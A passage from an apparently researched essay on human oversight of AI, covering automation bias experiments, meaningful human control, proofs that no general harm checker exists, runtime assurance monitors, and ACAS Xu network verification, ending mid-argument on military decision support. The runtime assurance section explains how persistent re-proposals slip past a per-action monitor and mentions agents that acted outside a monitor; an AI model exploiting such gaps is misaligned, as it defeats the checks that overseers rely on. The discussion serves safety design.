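*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that it weakens a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further, arguing that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on the technology, not from the technology itself. The Patriot cases only partly fit this view, because over-reliance mattered a great deal but only because the software had classified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

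The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject advice from a program that they have good reason to trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant went through these steps:

1. Practise telling their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's, with feedback after each of five attempts.
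2. Identify ten more aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each.
3. In most rounds, receive a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training, and they chose at random whether the recommendation was right.
4. Keep the first answer or change it.

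Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice supposedly came from an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while people who know more also know its limits.

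Changing an answer is the right response to good advice, so a change alone doesn't show bias. These percentages combine right and wrong recommendations, and they include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the scores for AI background were below about 0.31 and the highest was 0.86. Participants deferred most often to a human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

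Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public and argued that there is no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. But according to the Patriot inquiries, the Army had trained its crews to trust the system, which is a reason to expect a difference. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. If the curve is right, that holds for people who learn a lot, but automation bias might at first increase in an armed force that gives many people a brief introduction to AI.

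### Air traffic controllers who rejected their own solutions

Algorithm aversion matters more when a strategy may be good but looks wrong, like AlphaGo's move 37. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment in which 16 experienced air traffic controllers unknowingly judged their own work. They first kept simulated aircraft apart by hand. Each scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, and the researchers disguised repeated scenarios by rotating the map and renaming its points.

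About two weeks later, the same controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated adviser. In fact, half of the advice came from the controller's own earlier solutions and half from a colleague's different but workable solutions. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and they reported afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

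| Source of the advice | Accepted | Rejected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 25.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's solution | 56.6% | 43.4% | 5.9 seconds |

It would be easy to conclude that controllers reject their own ideas when they think a machine produced them. But the experiment did not include the same advice with a human label, so it can't show that. In a follow-up study, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested three possible explanations:

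- *Inconsistency.* Fourteen controllers and trainees solved the same conflict four times. Seven always steered the aircraft they had chosen behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice.
- *Dislike of machines.* Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from a person or from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. In a questionnaire, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer.
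- *An unclear display.* Nine trainees used two versions of the display. They found one of them much easier to understand, but this made no difference to how much advice they accepted.

Inconsistency seems the most likely explanation, although the samples were too small to settle it. Some of the "own" advice in the original experiment was also an average of a controller's solutions rather than an exact replay. In the follow-up, the trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations in their own style and 12 of 18 in someone else's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

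The 43.4% rejection rate is more worrying than the 25%, because the rejected advice was workable and came from trained colleagues. Controllers would presumably reject an even larger share of advice that no human would give, though neither study tested this. A veto is therefore a poor filter for unusual strategies, because many rejections will reflect the controller's personal style and not a fault in the advice.

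Controllers also took longer to reject a colleague's solution, averaging 7.2 seconds. In the drone example, a supervisor who took that long would have 2.8 seconds left, with the drones 168 metres apart, and would still need an alternative.

By contrast, the controllers accepted more of the advice when their workload was heavier, 74.6% in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure may have kept them from evaluating it fully. This did no harm in the experiment because all the advice was safe, but if a system sometimes gave bad advice, its supervisors would scrutinize it least when they were busiest. In the follow-up study, some controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

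A designer could get controllers to accept more of a program's advice by making it resemble each controller's own style. Westin warns that this could increase trust whether or not the program is reliable. Matching each controller's style would also discard the unusual strategies that might make the program worth having.

### How far training and better displays help

Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better procedures. *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarises a simulation by Borst and colleagues (2017) that gives this some experimental support. Some of the automated advice in the simulation was based on faulty sensor data. Borst and colleagues added explicit links between the radar picture and a diagram of the manoeuvres open to an aircraft. In complex traffic, people with these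 links were significantly better at detecting and diagnosing the faults.

This is stronger evidence about supervision than the acceptance studies provide, because it tested whether people catch bad advice. It should also apply to learned strategies when a display can show the relevant danger directly. A diagram can show whether a turn will keep two aircraft apart, whatever program suggested it, but it could not have shown why move 37 would prove useful many moves later.

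Explanations are harder to assess. The trainees in Westin and colleagues' study felt that the clearer display helped them understand the advice, but it showed only the traffic around an aircraft, not why the adviser had preferred one solution to another. The researchers also cite earlier work suggesting that a well-designed explanation can increase trust while concealing the automation's errors. Testing an explanation therefore requires giving users some wrong advice and seeing whether the explanation helps them reject it, not just asking whether they understand the system.

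The most useful figures on training come from Horowitz and Kahn. They looked at participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds and then changed an answer on an algorithm's advice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the changes that affected whether the answer was right corrected a mistake, and the other half introduced one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% corrected a mistake, but about three in ten still introduced one. The researchers didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with more background may have differed in other ways.

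After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for training on confusing scenarios that include surprises. This addresses the weakness the inquiries found, since crews had practised routines but had not practised doubting the system. It is a recommendation rather than a measured result, and such training may help less when the system's surprising action is correct.

None of these experiments used a current AI model as the adviser. Horowitz and Kahn's "AI algorithm" was a label on a prepared answer, and Westin's adviser was a recording. A language model can also generate arguments for its recommendation and replies to objections. These could help a supervisor find a weak point in the model's reasoning or persuade the supervisor to drop a justified doubt.

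Westin and colleagues suggest introducing an adviser in stages. At first it would solve problems much as the controller does, and as trust grew it would offer solutions further from the controller's habits. The controller might then consider a good but unfamiliar strategy on its merits. But the controller's trust would come from judging familiar advice, so it is no evidence that the unfamiliar advice is sound.

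## What theory and engineering can guarantee about an unpredictable system

Supervisors often can't judge a surprising action in the seconds they have, so people have to exercise much of their control before a system runs. How much they can control in advance depends on what counts as control and on what anyone can prove about a system whose strategies nobody foresaw.

### Tracking and tracing

A person in the loop may do no more than press a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, therefore set two conditions that do not mention the loop:

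- *Tracking.* The system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change to match.
- *Tracing.* At least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

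Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well on new pictures, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Move 37 seems to pass the tracking test. DeepMind's reason for running AlphaGo was to win under the rules of Go, and the search would probably have dropped the shoulder hit if Lee's stones had made it a losing move. AlphaGo's mistake after Lee's move 78 fails the test because the program's evaluation no longer matched the position on the board. Tracking can also hold in nearly every position but fail in a kind of position that nobody has tried. KataGo's tracking failed this way under the cyclic attack, even after three attempts at a defence. Santoni de Sio and van den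 Hoven accept that people may have to settle for tracking that is reliable enough for the purpose.

Tracing is easier to satisfy than it sounds because it requires an understanding of the system, not of each action. DeepMind's engineers knew that AlphaGo could play strange moves and make mistakes, and that the worst outcome was losing a match in public. By both conditions, move 37 was under meaningful human control, although nobody foresaw it, approved it or could have stopped it. That conclusion depends on the fact that a Go program's moves affect only the game. If engineers knew as little about what a program that steers aircraft would do next, they could not say what effects its next action might have.

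One person must also have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. The Patriot shootdowns were close to this case, since the developers knew of errors that the crews had not learned about.

On this account, people can control a system from a distance and well in advance. A pilot has no time to judge a collision-avoidance system's advice in an emergency, but he has a duty to make sure beforehand, through his own checks or those of others, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. Its designers have a duty to make that check possible. But control doesn't make the result good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions.

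### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, objects that some versions of the demand for meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". Groups such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have asked for human control over each individual attack. A weapon that operates without human involvement cannot meet that demand, whatever precautions its users take. The demand would also rule out anti-missile defences already in use, which often must act too quickly for a person to approve each attack.

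Wood also disputes tracking. Suppose he sets his office thermostat to 72°F and a colleague who falls ill in cool rooms visits. The thermostat can't respond to this moral reason for more heat, yet Wood plainly controls it. If the colleague falls ill, Wood has neglected a duty rather than lost control.

Both points have fair replies. Human Rights Watch was open about its position, writing in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee such control. Wood also quotes Roff, another critic of autonomous weapons, who maintains that the idea was always about processes and rules that humans create and govern, not direct physical control. As for the thermostat, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the reasons that count depend on the setting, and they expect a robot in health care to respond to distress more than one in a shop. By that standard, a thermostat could be good enough for an ordinary office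 but not for a ward of vulnerable patients. The disagreement is then mostly about whether to call its use on the ward a loss of control or a bad choice of equipment.

Wood proposes that people control a weapon by setting limits in advance, such as its range, running time, sensors, area and types of target. For example, an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer might be acceptable if used only at night and far from any building site. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" to keep people responsible for autonomous weapons. Schraagen (2024) argues that meaningful human control is possible because machines only ever have "bounded autonomy".

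Wood sets two requirements that bear on emergent strategies. He excludes systems that keep learning while in use, and he requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. A fuel limit holds whatever strategy the system adopts, but a limit on how it behaves within its permitted area is of little use unless somebody can show that the system will comply with it.

### Why no general test for harm can exist

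An argument from the theory of computation appears to rule this out. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, set out to show that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. Their proof goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker, Harm(R, D). For any program R and input D, it works out in a finite time whether running R on D will harm people, and it is always right.
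2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. The checker's answer about HaltHarm therefore also reveals whether T ever finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this out for every program and input. So the checker cannot exist.

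Suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. To judge this version of HaltHarm, a checker would have to determine whether such a number exists, which has been an open question in mathematics since 1742.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that perfect containment is also impossible, because a container that stops a program only when it would do harm requires a checker that can always tell whether a program will do harm, and no such checker can exist. They apply this result to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person, by assuming that it could run any program.

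The proof is sound, but it concerns a single checker that must handle every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about control, notes that the result covers only arbitrary programs. It doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. For example, it is easy to show that a program which adds two numbers and stops will finish. The result also leaves room for a checker that may answer "don't know". Such a checker can be right every time it labels a program safe, but it will reject some harmless ones.

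*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) builds on this. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a tester could in principle try them all. This soon becomes impossible in practice, because a network with only five 32-bit inputs has 2^160 possible input combinations, a 49-digit number. A network is also no longer guaranteed to finish if a designer puts it in a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps calling a language model until the model signals that the task is done. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the loop to end.

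Alfonseca and colleagues had already granted that proofs work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argued that the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people want it to solve. This objection is reasonable for a machine meant to do anything, but weak for a drone controller with one job.

Change is a harder problem for present systems. According to Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, one fixed finite system can in principle be checked, but no general procedure can tell whether a property that holds now will survive the system's next modification of itself. This preprint applies the older kind of proof to self-modification, so it has the same loophole: engineers can restrict the changes or check each new version. They do have to check again, because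 a certificate for one version of a network does not cover the version that further training produces.

### Runtime assurance and a worked example

Engineers can avoid much of this work by proving something about a simpler device between the network and the machine. In *runtime assurance*, this device is a verified monitor that overrides the complex controller before it can break a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, introduce the idea with a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the third shout, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above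 the ground.

The controller may be a person, a neural network or anything else. The monitor lets the controller's commands through as long as they are safe. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, or a filter changes the command just enough to make it safe. Because the proof covers the monitor and the backup, engineers can retrain the controller without redoing the proof. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) is about such a filter on the X-62A, a modified F-16 used as a test aircraft.

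Take two drones with a separation minimum of 100 metres, the smallest distance that they may have between them. They are closing at 40 metres a second, and an escape manoeuvre takes 5 seconds to complete. To be safe, the designer assumes that the drones keep closing at full speed until the manoeuvre is complete. The monitor must then act at a distance of at least

100 + 40 × 5 = 300 metres.

If the monitor waits to act until the drones are 250 metres apart, they may end up only 50 metres apart. They are still within the limit at 250 metres, but it may already be too late to keep them there. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *allowed* states, in which the limit holds now, from *safe* states, from which the system can stay within it. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state but not a safe one, because it cannot stop in time. The monitor has to keep the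 system in safe states.

Real equipment needs a larger margin. The extra figures here are invented, and each row includes the allowances above it.

| What the designer allows for | Calculation | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|
| The escape manoeuvre alone | 100 + 40 × 5 | 300 m |
| The monitor checks only once a second | 100 + 40 × 6 | 340 m |
| The sensor may overstate the distance by 20 m | 100 + 40 × 6 + 20 | 360 m |
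| The other drone may speed up, so that they close at 60 m/s | 100 + 60 × 6 + 20 | 480 m |

With a margin of 480 metres, the monitor will interrupt many manoeuvres that would have ended well, including some clever ones that the controller discovered in training. But it allows any strategy that stays clear of the limit, however strange, so nobody has to judge whether a manoeuvre looks right. The experts in Seoul and the air traffic controllers in Westin's experiment got that judgement wrong.

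Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, ask when such a guarantee holds for every possible controller, even a hostile one. They found a trap in a common design, in which the monitor tests each proposed action separately and has, say, a 5% chance of passing a bad one. Many AI systems simply propose something else after a rejection. If all the proposals are bad and the test's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is

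1 − 0.95^k

after k proposals, which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. No ill will is needed for this, only persistence. The remedy is to have the monitor work out the whole set of permitted actions first, and to control the chance that the set contains any bad action at all. The controller may then pick from the set however it likes.

The guarantee also requires that the controller have no way to act except through the monitor. OpenAI's agents had other ways to act when they attacked Hugging Face. This requirement is easier to enforce on a drone, whose motors can be controlled through a single circuit, than on a program that can write and run its own code.

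Small risks also accumulate over a run, and Wan and colleagues calculate an upper bound by adding the risks at every step to the risk that the design itself is faulty. If a monitor acts ten times a second and each decision carries a risk of one in a million, the steps alone bring the bound to 3.6% after an hour. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation uses a figure of one in a billion for its most serious failures. Testing alone could hardly show that a learned monitor was that reliable, which is one reason to keep the monitor simple enough to verify by proof.

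### ACAS X and the verification of its neural networks

Sometimes the safety device is itself too complicated to check by reading it. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both aircraft at Überlingen, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a different approach, in which a computer works out the advice by optimisation:

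1. Engineers describe an encounter by a few quantities, such as the difference in altitude, the climb rates and the time until the aircraft pass. They estimate how likely each situation is to lead to each possible next one.
2. They assign costs, with a very high cost for a collision and small ones for alerting the crew or changing earlier advice.
3. The computer works backwards from the end of the encounter and calculates, for every situation s and piece of advice a, cost(s, a) = immediate cost + average of the lowest cost available in the next situation.
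4. It stores the results in a large table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the lowest cost.

In an example with invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If the risk of collision is 0.5% without advice and 0.1% with an instruction to climb, the expected penalty is 5 for no alert and 1 + 1 = 2 for the instruction, so the system issues the instruction. If the risk without advice is only 0.15%, the expected penalty for no alert is 1.5, so the system issues none. The timing follows from the penalties and probabilities, not from a rule someone wrote about when to alert, so the advice is an emergent strategy in the sense used here, though engineers can look it up entry by entry.

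Looking up entries in the table doesn't show that the advice is safe over a whole encounter. *Formal Verification of ACAS X* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) proved, under stated assumptions, which encounters a given piece of advice would resolve safely. It also compared this result with the version of the table then under development and found cases in which the table's advice conflicted with the theorem.

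The version for drones, ACAS Xu, gives advice on turning. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in under 3 megabytes. This saved memory but made the system opaque again, because advice can be looked up in a table but can't be read directly from a network's weights. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to prove properties of these networks.

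Each network has 300 internal units. A unit calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is linear, and a standard method can search all the inputs that fit that pattern at once. For example, a tiny network that calculates max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1, but checking two cases, x above zero and x below, is enough to prove that its output never exceeds 1. With 300 units there could be 2^300 patterns, but Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and it usually splits far fewer than 300 units on any branch of its search. It either proves that no input in a given range breaks the required property or produces one that does.

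Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on one network and others on most of them. These five give a fair idea of the range:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching | Never report "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
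| Other aircraft far away and much slower | Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Large vertical separation, earlier advice was a weak left turn | Report "clear of conflict" or repeat the advice | 1 | Counterexample |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer in the time allowed |

The 35 counterexamples are less alarming than they look, because a network that underrates "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away will mostly cause needless turns. Simulations had already revealed a mismatch between the network and the original table, which one counterexample confirmed. Much of the method's value is in finding such faults before flight.

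A proof of this kind covers every input in the stated range, which no amount of testing could do. But it establishes only the stated property, and each property concerns a single piece of advice. Researchers had been proving properties of these networks for five years when Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters. They made assumptions that favoured the networks, namely perfect sensors, instant obedience and another aircraft that flies straight, and still found encounters that ended in collision. Their result concerns an early prototype, not equipment in service.

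The other limit on verification is the size of the network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method, and one of their proofs for a single network took about 50 hours. Faster tools have followed, but the policy network in the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had about 830,000 units of the same type, going by Silver and colleagues' description. As of October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as out of reach. It recommends complementing verification with runtime assurance, which restricts what the learned controller may do when nobody can verify the controller itself.

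### What the guarantees depend on

All these guarantees start from a limit that somebody can write as a formula. A separation minimum qualifies. If two drones at the same altitude have positions (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the 100-metre limit is

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 100 ≥ 0

Anyone given the same positions will get the same answer, and a computer can calculate it many times a second. People may argue about whether 100 metres is the right distance, but they can do that before the flight.

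The law of war also sets a limit, called proportionality. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. One could try to write this as

expected civilian harm ≤ k × military advantage

The left side is an estimate of something countable, but the right side has no agreed unit, and its value depends on the plan. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal if an enemy column will cross it tonight, and almost nothing if the column has already turned back. There is no agreed value for k either, and many people would deny that there could be one. A programmer could still choose numbers, and a monitor could enforce the formula perfectly, but the proof would show only that the weapon complied with the programmer's numbers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore conclude that the weapons of their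 time could not track the reasoning that proportionality requires.

In war, a monitor can enforce a substitute rule such as "no strike within 500 metres of a hospital". Rules like this are worth having because they prevent some unlawful attacks, but a person still has to decide whether an attack that the monitor permits is proportionate.

Even with a perfect formula, the monitor needs sensors that can tell a safe situation from a dangerous one. Wan and colleagues quantify this limit. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce exactly the same readings, a monitor that permits an action 90% of the time in the safe one will also permit it 90% of the time in the dangerous one, and better software won't help. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position and needed another source of information.

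The fallback must also remain available. A drone that plans to escape by climbing needs battery power and empty air above it. These conditions are easy to meet in open sky, but where dozens of drones fly close together, one drone's escape may take it within 100 metres of another, whose monitor then starts its own escape. A monitor verified for two aircraft may therefore fail with twenty. The safety limits of trading firms had a similar defect in 2010, because stopping was safe for each firm only while others kept buying.

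The guarantees also depend on how other agents behave. The figure of 300 metres holds only if the other drone does not speed up, and ACAS X relies on estimates of how pilots and aircraft behave. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs too much from the model behind it. Designers can allow for some difference by assuming the worst, which causes more interruptions, or by having the machines coordinate, as TCAS does. Coordination fails if one crew does not follow the system's instruction, as happened at Überlingen. If the other agents are learning systems, they may settle into a new convention after the engineers have finished their proof. The model of the traffic will then be out of date even though nobody has changed the monitor.

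## Philosophical arguments about who is responsible for an opaque decision

A monitor can enforce only the limits someone has written down. A learned system can stay within all of them and still cause harm through a decision that nobody foresaw or can explain. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone is responsible for such harm. They disagree partly because "responsible" can mean that someone should explain the decision, that someone deserves blame for it, or both.

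### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the usual rule that responsibility for what a machine does depends on control over it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that works normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A user who knows what a machine will do can control it, and loses that control when the machine does something else.

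Learning machines don't fit this rule. Matthias imagined a lift that keeps adjusting to the flow of passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. The wait was not an ordinary defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. An expert could check every decision, but people want such machines mainly where no expert is available or fast enough.

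Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the problem to war. In his example, an aircraft under the control of an AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has not mistaken them for someone else. It has reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but they do not justify it. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility:

- *The programmers.* If they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. If the weapon learns and chooses for itself, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
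- *The commanding officer.* An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks it unfair to treat the officer in the same way when the machine really chose the target.
- *The machine.* Holding something responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to answer for what they do.

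Taken together, the two papers give this argument:

1. A person is responsible for a machine's act only if that person could control and foresee the act.
2. Nobody can control or foresee a particular act of a learning machine.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm that the act causes.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills.
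6. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Matthias argued mainly for premises 1 and 2. He expected people to keep using learning machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as traffic control, and he wanted morality and law to adapt. Sparrow defended premises 3 and 5 and concluded that armed forces should not deploy these weapons.

Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap applies only to machines that act on goals of their own. He accepts that the officer remains responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as with artillery. AlphaGo's move 37 was an unforeseen means to a goal that DeepMind had set, and a weapon that surprised its users only in that way would be closer to artillery. Matthias's argument does cover such a weapon, most clearly if it keeps learning while in use.

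### Tracing responsibility to the decision to deploy

Critics often dispute premise 1. Someone who knowingly takes a risk can be responsible for the result without foreseeing the particular act that causes it. A paper from the Dutch security think tank HCSS (2025) applies this to self-learning weapons. If politicians or commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon might unpredictably kill large numbers of people, and they deployed it anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

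Suppose tests show that a weapon picks a wrong target once in 200 attacks, and a commander orders 100 attacks. She cannot tell which attack will go wrong, but the chance that at least one will is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

Matthias anticipated this reply, writing that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and therefore does not answer the question of responsibility. He is right that the commander can't use the figure to foresee any single error. But a driver who speeds through a village doesn't know whom he will hit either, and few people would excuse him for that reason.

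The commander's choice also counts against premise 2. She decides whether, where and when to send the weapon, and if she had held it back, its victims would have lived. This gives her real control, though not over the choice of targets once the weapon is on its way.

Other authors spread responsibility more widely. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among many people. Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage" that comes from treating a machine as partly an agent. It gives designers, deployers and operators separate duties and concludes that AI concentrates human responsibility. Sparrow also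 thinks that the machine bears no responsibility, so the argument against him depends on the claim that each group of people had a duty it could have met.

Having many responsible people can be a problem too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it has little effect. If fifty people each contributed a little to a harmful decision, they may all be responsible without any of them feeling obliged to change anything.

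Tracing responsibility to the decision to deploy a system works best when the people who deployed it knew the size of the risk, and less well when the fault was hidden. The researchers who attacked KataGo knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness before 2022, although people had used the program heavily for years. If a carefully tested weapon had a comparable fault, the authority that approved it would have known only that it might contain unknown faults. Since that is true of almost any complex machine, it can hardly be enough for blame.

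### Whether a gap would matter

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard 2020) denies that a gap exists. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to people, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, there is still no gap, because the demand to blame somebody had no basis. Tigard also suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines, which would weaken premise 3.

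The second half of the dilemma seems right for a lightning strike but is less convincing for a weapon, because people choose their weapons. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to choosing a weapon that regularly leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

Peter Königs disputes premise 5. According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Königs grants that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that the gaps have to be a problem. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This reply is mainly about words, and Königs could make the same claim using a different term.

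The disagreement is clearest in a choice between two hypothetical weapons: one that wrongfully kills 20 people, with somebody responsible for each death, and one that wrongfully kills five, with nobody responsible for any of them. Premise 5 forbids the second weapon, which is hard to accept if nothing else differs. Sparrow would answer that other things do differ. He thinks that respect for an enemy requires someone to take responsibility for killing him, and that relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened. He also expects that wars would be fought much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes. If he is right about that, the second weapon might lead to more than five wrongful deaths.

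Other replies compare machines with people. *Find the Gap* notes that people often lack full knowledge and control of their own actions, and that we hold one another responsible anyway, partly because doing so helps make people more responsible. This also challenges premise 1. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by the US defence institute DKI APCSS, adds that human decisions in war have always been opaque, because fear, memory and time pressure shape them. An AI system can at least record the information it considered and the options it rejected. Such a record would help an inquiry, but DeepMind had one for AlphaGo and still could not explain the network's evaluations.

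Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the gap is a set of problems. They distinguish:

- the *culpability gap*, in which nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm;
- the *moral accountability gap*, in which people cannot explain to one another what they did through an opaque system;
- the *public accountability gap*, in which officials cannot explain such a decision to citizens;
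- the *active responsibility gap*, in which the people who build or use a system do not recognise or fulfil their duty to prevent harm.

This explains why some of the replies seem to address different problems. If a minister was at fault for a wrongful attack and resigns, she has closed the culpability gap, but the victims' relatives still don't know why the system chose that target. A complete explanation would help them without showing that anyone was to blame. The tracing condition for meaningful human control mostly concerns the last gap, since it requires somebody to understand the system and their own duties before anything goes wrong.

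More recent work also analyses the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the dispute to an older one about what role reactions such as resentment should play in a theory of responsibility. Someone who thinks that being responsible means deserving resentment will find gaps more easily than someone who thinks it means owing an explanation or a remedy.

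### Simpson's argument from move 37

Most of this debate concerns weapons that act alone. Simpson argues that the same problem arises when an AI only gives advice and a human commander decides. Sparrow had already noticed this. In his example, a fighter pilot decides whether to shoot, but relies on a computer that marks each object on the screen as friend or foe.

Simpson is concerned with decision-support systems, which recommend a course of action to a person who formally decides. In a military headquarters, a staff works out possible courses of action and the commander chooses one. Simpson expects AI to produce some of these options, and occasionally one with the "unpredictable brilliance" of move 37. For example, it might recommend sending a tank into a town, although an army would normally send soldiers on foot because tanks are vulnerable among buildings. The AI may have calculated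 that few enemy soldiers are in the town and that only a tank can get through fast enough to capture a bridge. The commander may see the recommendation but not the calculation.

His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI adviser is most valuable when it recommends a good plan that the commander and her staff would not have chosen.
2. Such a plan looks wrong by the accepted principles of her profession, so her own judgement counts against it.
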